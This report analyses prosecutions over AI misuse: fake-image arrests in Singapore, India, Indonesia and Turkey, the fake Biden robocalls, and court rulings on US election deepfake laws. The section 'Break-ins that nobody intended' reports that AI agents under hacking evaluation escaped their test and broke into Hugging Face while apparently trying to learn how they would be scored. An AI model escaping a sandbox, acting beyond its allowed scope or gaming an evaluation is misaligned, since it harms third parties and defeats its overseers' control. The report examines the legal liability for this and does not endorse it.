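None of these men seems to have hidden his identity well, and investigators did not depend on tracing a careful offender through foreign companies in any of the cases. As with hackers, the AI offenders who reach court are those who make mistakes or have victims close by. The heaviest punishment came mostly from older laws, so anyone trying to deter child abuse images or fraud could already have pointed to long sentences before any legislature mentioned AI.

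### Break-ins that nobody intended

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated in August and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. No person appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit is civil, and no criminal charge or inquiry over the break-in seems to have become public.

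Hacking laws are hard to apply to this case. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover reckless or accidental damage, but they still require intentional entry. In England the defendant must know that the access is unauthorised. A court cannot convict an AI agent because it is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to prove that an employee meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's staff meant them to attack only targets inside a closed test.

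The nearest precedent for an escaped AI agent is an early case under the act. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of machines. Morris said he had not intended any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers. A company whose agents escape can make the stronger argument that nobody intended the entry either.

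Under US federal law, a company is usually criminally liable only if an employee commits a crime on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors might instead argue that managers were wilfully blind, meaning they believed a break-in was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. Wilful blindness gets easier to prove with each incident, because a company that repeats a test with the same weak barriers can hardly claim surprise.

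Legislators could create an offence that doesn't require intent. The US Clean Water Act already makes negligent pollution a crime, with up to a year in prison for a first conviction. A similar rule for people who run AI agents would also avoid the problem of attribution, because a laboratory is easy to identify. But it would let prosecutors charge a very wide range of people and companies. A student whose coding agent guesses a password would be as guilty as a company that loses control of a thousand agents, and would cost much less to prosecute. Limiting the offence to large operators or serious damage would remove most of the risk that prosecutors pursue minor cases like the student's.

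The civil suit requires none of this. California only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, and it can ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. The case may also uncover internal documents about what staff knew beforehand, which prosecutors would want to read before deciding whether anyone committed a crime.

Deliberate hackers may also blame the AI agent. Someone who uses one to hack a company's network can say that he asked for a harmless security check and the agent went too far. His recorded instructions, if police can get them, will usually show whether that is true.

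## Arrests and prosecutions over AI-made political content and false news

Police in several countries have begun to arrest people over AI-made pictures of politicians and AI-made false alarms. Prosecutors in Nigeria and Bangladesh used broad cybercrime laws against journalists, and they or others could do the same to people who mock officials with AI. No country seems to publish a count of such cases, so almost everything known about them comes from the press. Newspapers are more likely to cover an arrest over a picture of a president than one over a picture of a neighbour, and they often stop reporting before the case ends. The six cases compared below can show how these arrests happen, but not how common they are.

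### Telling selective enforcement from ordinary policing

Selective enforcement means choosing whom to prosecute, among many who break a law, by something other than the harm they did. An arrest over a fake picture of a president doesn't prove it, since the picture may have been part of a fraud. Six questions help to tell the difference:

- Who complained? A voter who received a false message has been wronged in a way that a minister who dislikes a joke has not.
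- Who is the accused? A run of opposition activists and satirists is more suspicious than a run of swindlers.
- Which law did police use? Vague offences leave them more choice.
- What harm can prosecutors show, beyond offence to an official?
- How did police identify the person? A signed account takes hardly any work.
- Did police ignore similar content that favoured the government?

The last question matters most, and it is the hardest to answer because it requires knowing who else broke the law. Suppose critics and supporters of a government post equal numbers of illegal fakes and police choose among them at random. The chance that four arrests in a row would all be of critics is one in 16, or about 6%. If critics post 90% of the illegal fakes, the chance is 66%, and the same four arrests would be very weak evidence of bias. Nobody has counted the fakes in any of the countries below.

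### The crocodile in Pandan Reservoir

On 20 August 2026, Ye Lin, a 30-year-old landscaper from Myanmar, used an AI tool to add a crocodile to a photo he had taken of a reservoir in Singapore. He told a colleague he had seen the animal. The picture reached PUB, the national water agency, which stopped all rowing and canoeing there for two days and searched for the crocodile with the parks board. Chua (2026) reports in *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image* that the parks board also hired a specialist to track it.

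Prosecutors charged Ye Lin on 29 September with transmitting a false message and with obstructing justice, as Tan reported in *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (2026). The false-message charge carried up to three years in prison, a fine of up to S$10,000 (about $7,800) or both. The obstruction charge, for deleting the image and the app, carried up to seven years, according to Lim (2026) in *Man, 30, to be charged over fake photo of crocodile sighting*. TechRadar added the two maximums for its headline, *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for AI crocodile picture*. After he pleaded guilty, a judge sentenced him on 3 December to five weeks in jail, about 1% of the ten years in the headline, taking the obstruction charge into account.

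PUB's AI checks on the picture were inconclusive, but a PUB employee then found screenshots of an AI chat on Ye Lin's phone, and he confessed. He had used the AI tool twice, the second time to persuade his supervisor that the crocodile was real. Three weeks after the hoax, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament that police may order a forensic examination of suspicious images, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting* (2026).

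Most of the answers to the six questions suggest ordinary policing. The agency that complained had spent public money on a search. The accused had no political aim and told the court he did it for his own amusement. He was easy to find because he worked for a PUB contractor, but the police did not pass over a better suspect.

The offence is broad, though. Guilt depends on whether the sender knew the message was false, and the reservoir's closure seems to have mattered more for the sentence. AcademicJobs, a careers website, reports that another man pleaded guilty to the same offence in June 2026 over a message that combined an image of a fire with a reference to a bomb at the Marina Bay Sands resort. The site names the statute as the Miscellaneous Offences (Public Order and Nuisance) Act, a general public-order law. Prosecutors asked for four to eight weeks in that case, so Ye Lin's five weeks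 looks like a typical sentence for a false alarm.

Singapore prosecutes false claims about its government under a separate law, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA). In March 2026 police announced charges against a man over a video posted in August 2025. He had already received conditional warnings for earlier TikTok videos, one of which claimed that the government could trace votes in order to punish voters, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Man to be charged with offences under the Penal Code and POFMA* (2026). The police statement doesn't mention AI. The claim about votes could frighten people out of voting freely, but the state is deciding whether to prosecute speech about itself. If AI-made satire leads to political prosecutions in Singapore, they are more likely to come under a law like POFMA than under the one used against Ye Lin.

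### Pictures of presidents and ministers

In July 2026, police in the Indian state of Odisha arrested a 19-year-old who ran a comic Instagram account under his own first name. IANS's *Odisha* (2026) reports that he allegedly posted AI-made or altered images and reels of the state's chief minister, Mohan Charan Majhi, with obscene language and vulgar gestures. Police cited the penal code and the Information Technology Act.

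Officers found the posts on 4 July during what they called routine social media patrolling, and they arrested him on 7 July. Stigler and Stuntz would expect police to like easy cases such as this one. The only harm alleged was to the dignity of officials, though some of the reels may still have been illegal, since Indian law punishes obscenity.

In September 2025 the Assam branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs both Assam and Odisha, posted an AI video that showed Muslims taking over Assam if the party lost power. The opposition Congress party complained to the police, but no arrest seems to have followed. The comparison is imperfect because a different state's police handled the complaint and the alleged offence was different, but it suggests that the accused's position matters, since a 19-year-old villager usually lacks the lawyers that a party's social media team has.

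Indonesia has a clearer case of satire. In May 2025 police arrested a student at the Bandung Institute of Technology over an AI-made picture of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. They made the arrest under the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, Indonesia's main cybercrime statute. One article they cited sets a penalty of up to 12 years in prison for manipulating electronic data to make it look authentic. Lawmakers presumably had forged records in mind, and few people would have taken the picture for a news photograph. Police released her within a week, after public criticism.

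The student's treatment resembles that of Indonesians who used no AI. *Arrests over posts on Prabowo’s Iran remark raise free speech alarm* (Lai, 2026) describes two men whom police arrested under the same law in August 2026 for online comments about the president's remark on Iran's nuclear capability. *Meme creator’s release fails to ease free speech fears* (Uli, 2026) reports that a month earlier, police had released a content creator accused over a satirical post but kept him as a suspect. It is unclear whether he had used AI. In Indonesia, the subject of a post seems to matter more than the tool that made it.

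The other two arrests don't fit the pattern of punishing satire. In September 2026 Turkish police detained a 53-year-old man in Ankara who had posted AI-made photos of himself with President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and the justice minister, Akın Gürlek. RT and Sputnik Iran, both Russian state outlets, covered the case. According to Sputnik Iran, he wanted to look well connected, and police suspected him of influence-peddling as well as spreading false information. Selling false access to a justice minister can do harm, though neither outlet described any victims. A headline such as "man arrested over fake Erdoğan photos" would make the case sound like censorship, so counts based on headlines can mislead.

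That same month, police in the Indian state of Haryana arrested two people who had allegedly used a chatbot to make an image of a violent scene with a police officer. They allegedly spread it as an image of a real incident, according to NDTV's *Haryana Police Arrest 2 For Creating Violent AI Image Of Cop* (2026). A believable fake of police violence can start a riot. It can also embarrass the police, who investigated this case themselves.

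The table compares these cases with the American one described next.

| Case | Law | Harm alleged or shown | How the person came to light | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile, Singapore | General offence of sending false messages | Two-day closure and a search | A colleague received it; AI chat on his phone | Five weeks in prison |
| Chief minister, Odisha | Penal code and Information Technology Act | Insult and obscenity | Police patrol of Instagram | Arrest |
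| Police officer, Haryana | Not reported | Passing off a violent scene as real | Not reported | Two arrests |
| Presidents' kiss, Indonesia | Cybercrime law | Insult and "manipulated" data | Social media post | Released within a week |
| Erdoğan photos, Turkey | Suspected influence-peddling and false information | A false claim of access to ministers | Social media posts | Detention |
| Biden calls, New Hampshire | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Thousands of calls discouraging voting | Phone company records | Acquittal; separate $6 million penalty |

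Police are not known to have used an AI-specific offence in any of the six arrests. Two, in Odisha and Indonesia, look like punishment for mockery. In the other four, the content could have deceived someone in a way that mattered.

A government can also punish AI satire without charging anyone. In December 2024 unidentified men seized several young critics of Kenya's president, William Ruto. Some had shared AI-made images of him, including one of him in a coffin. Police denied involvement, and several of the missing reappeared in early January. Better-drafted cybercrime laws would not protect people in that position.

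### The fake Biden calls

The best-documented case of AI-made election deception had two opposite outcomes. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Biden's, telling them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging it.

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how Kramer made the calls. He wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He gave it to an acquaintance, a street magician, who cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software for $150. Kramer then picked a caller ID number that belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. A calling company placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m.

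Investigators traced the calls quickly because American phone companies have a system for doing so. In a reply dated ten days after the calls, an industry group identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company to carry them. Lingo named its customer, and that customer named the firm that placed the calls, which had worked for Kramer. By 7 February, 17 days after the calls, investigators had written confirmation from at least one company in the chain. The trace worked even though Kramer had disguised the number, because each company knew whom it billed.

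State prosecutors brought more than two dozen criminal charges, Fortune reported in May 2024, and the FCC proposed a $6 million fine the same day. The two proceedings went very differently, as the table shows.

| | Criminal trial | FCC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the authorities had to prove | That he tried to suppress votes or impersonated a candidate | That he knowingly used a false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm |
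| Who decided | A jury, beyond reasonable doubt | The commissioners, one of whom dissented |
| Kramer's response | Contested the charges | Acknowledged receipt, gave no substantive answer |
| Time from the calls to the result | Almost 17 months | Eight months |
| Result | Acquitted on all charges | $6 million, or about $626 per call |

In June 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*; Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, but Kramer's lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date, and that Biden had not entered it as a candidate. Kramer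 also said he wanted to show the need for rules on AI.

The FCC had an easier job because its case rested on who owned a phone number, which is simpler to establish than whether a call was meant to stop people from voting. It still had to find an intent to cause harm, and it cited the deepfake voice as evidence, but nobody argued the other side. A penalty order is only a demand for money, so if Kramer doesn't pay, the Justice Department has to sue him to collect. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, WBUR reported in August 2024. Companies with a business to protect are easier to collect from, and a phone carrier that has paid once will probably check its customers more carefully.

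The case shows no sign of having been chosen for political reasons on any of the six questions. The voter whose number Kramer had stolen complained, and thousands of people received a misleading call. A Republican governor had chosen the state attorney general who prosecuted Kramer, so the attorney general had no obvious reason to protect Biden. It is not known how many people stayed at home because of the call.

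### American courts and the election deepfake laws

Several US states have passed laws against election deepfakes, and most of the court challenges came from satirists. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber who calls himself Mr Reagan, published a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying that it was.

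California responded with AB 2839, which let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. Judge John Mendez permanently struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025). He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them, citing the Biden calls among the state's examples. But he ruled that AB 2839 restricted more speech than necessary, which the First Amendment does not allow for a law that singles out political speech by its content.

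One of Mendez's objections closely matches the last of the six questions. The law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in the result, but not those that flattered a candidate or inspired confidence. He called this the "essence of viewpoint discrimination". An official could have treated supporters leniently and critics strictly simply by applying the law as written. South Korea's election ban avoids this fault because it covers praise as well as attacks, but it therefore restricts more speech.

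Mendez also objected to the number of possible plaintiffs. Libel law lets the person who suffered the harm sue, but under AB 2839 "almost anyone" could "act as a censorship czar". The many failed cyber libel complaints in the Philippines support his worry. California's law was civil, so its failure suggests that a civil remedy is not necessarily gentler than a criminal one.

Earlier that month, Mendez had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove users' deepfakes of candidates close to elections, Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

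Hawaii went further than California and made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The law's wording, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), did not require intent to deceive. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Hawaii court blocks state's satire censorship law* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the satirical website The Babylon Bee, says violators could go to jail. People could avoid liability by adding large disclaimers, but the lawyers argued that these would ruin the joke. Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional in January 2026. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) describes the law as an overly broad response and the ruling as a victory for satire.

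Minnesota's criminal law remains in force, but no appeals court has decided whether it is constitutional. From 2023, it was a crime there to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the subject's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person sharing it must know, or have good reason to know, that it is fake. In 2024, legislators extended the periods covered and added that a state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. A conviction could therefore remove an elected politician from office, a much heavier penalty than a fine.

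Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post, asked the courts to block the law. A federal appeals court refused in February 2026, for reasons set out in the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Kohls could not sue because a video labelled as parody is too obviously unreal to count as a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue, but she had voted for the law and then waited 16 months to challenge it without a good explanation. The court did not address whether the law violates free speech.

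X Corp., which owns the platform, has had little more success. In December 2025, a federal judge rejected its attempt to win the case early, finding that it had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. FindLaw reports that the judge dismissed its claim that the law was too vague but put its free speech claim on hold. *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case summary by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, adds that the court may coordinate the two cases. It also reports that the judge threw out a statement by one of the state's experts on the dangers of deepfakes, who had used ChatGPT to prepare it and had cited a journal article that didn't exist.

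The appeals court's reading protects satirists who label their work, but the label is easily lost when somebody else shares it. People reposted Kohls's video more than 240,000 times. If Minnesotans, who make up 1.7% of the US population, made a proportionate share of those reposts, they made about 4,000. Some would have carried the label, and prosecutors would have to prove an intent to affect the election, but the law could still have covered more people than any prosecutor could charge over one video. Kohls and Franson's lawyers argued that subjective terms such as "realistic" would "invite discriminatory enforcement", as MediaPost reported in *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. No prosecution over the video seems to have become public, so the concern is still hypothetical.

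### Whether narrower tools would be enough

Supporters of these laws have a serious argument. A spokesperson for California's governor told Fortune in 2024 that the laws protect democracy while leaving satire alone. The state's expert in the California case testified that political deepfakes stick in people's memory and spread too fast for governments to correct. In the Singapore hoax, a single picture closed a public facility for two days. A better-timed fake of a shooting or a closed polling station could do much more harm, which a penalty months later couldn't undo.

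Speed is a weak argument for criminal law in particular, though, because trials are slow. On 22 January, a day before the vote, the White House confirmed that the Biden call was fake. The criminal verdict came almost 17 months later. Prosecution could still help if fear of it deters others from doing what Kramer did, but his acquittal makes that less likely. The FCC also acted without waiting for a new statute. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, it confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI clones.

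Labelling works well for honest satirists but badly for liars, who won't comply. Failing to post a label the government has ordered can also be a crime. In April 2026 Singapore's POFMA Office announced a charge against a woman for not posting a government-ordered correction notice on her posts about executions and the burden of proof in drug trials. A government that can order labels on speech about its own conduct, and prosecute those who refuse, has much of the power that critics fear a ban would give it.

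Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive a court challenge. One would cover only false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, and another would cover provably false statements about when, where or how to vote. He also suggested letting only candidates who suffered actual harm sue, and paying for public education. None of these measures would make the Odisha teenager's reels or the Indonesian student's image of a kiss an election crime.

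Prosecutors might not have been able to convict Kramer under a ban on lies about voting procedure, however. His message gave no wrong date or polling place. It told Democrats to save their vote for November, which implies that they could vote only once, but a defence lawyer could call that bad advice instead of a false statement. A law against using an imitation of a real person's voice to discourage voting would fit his conduct better. Prosecutors would still have to prove the purpose of the call, but they could prove the imitation with the $150 payment and the audio file. The law would not cover comedians whose imitations don't discourage voting.
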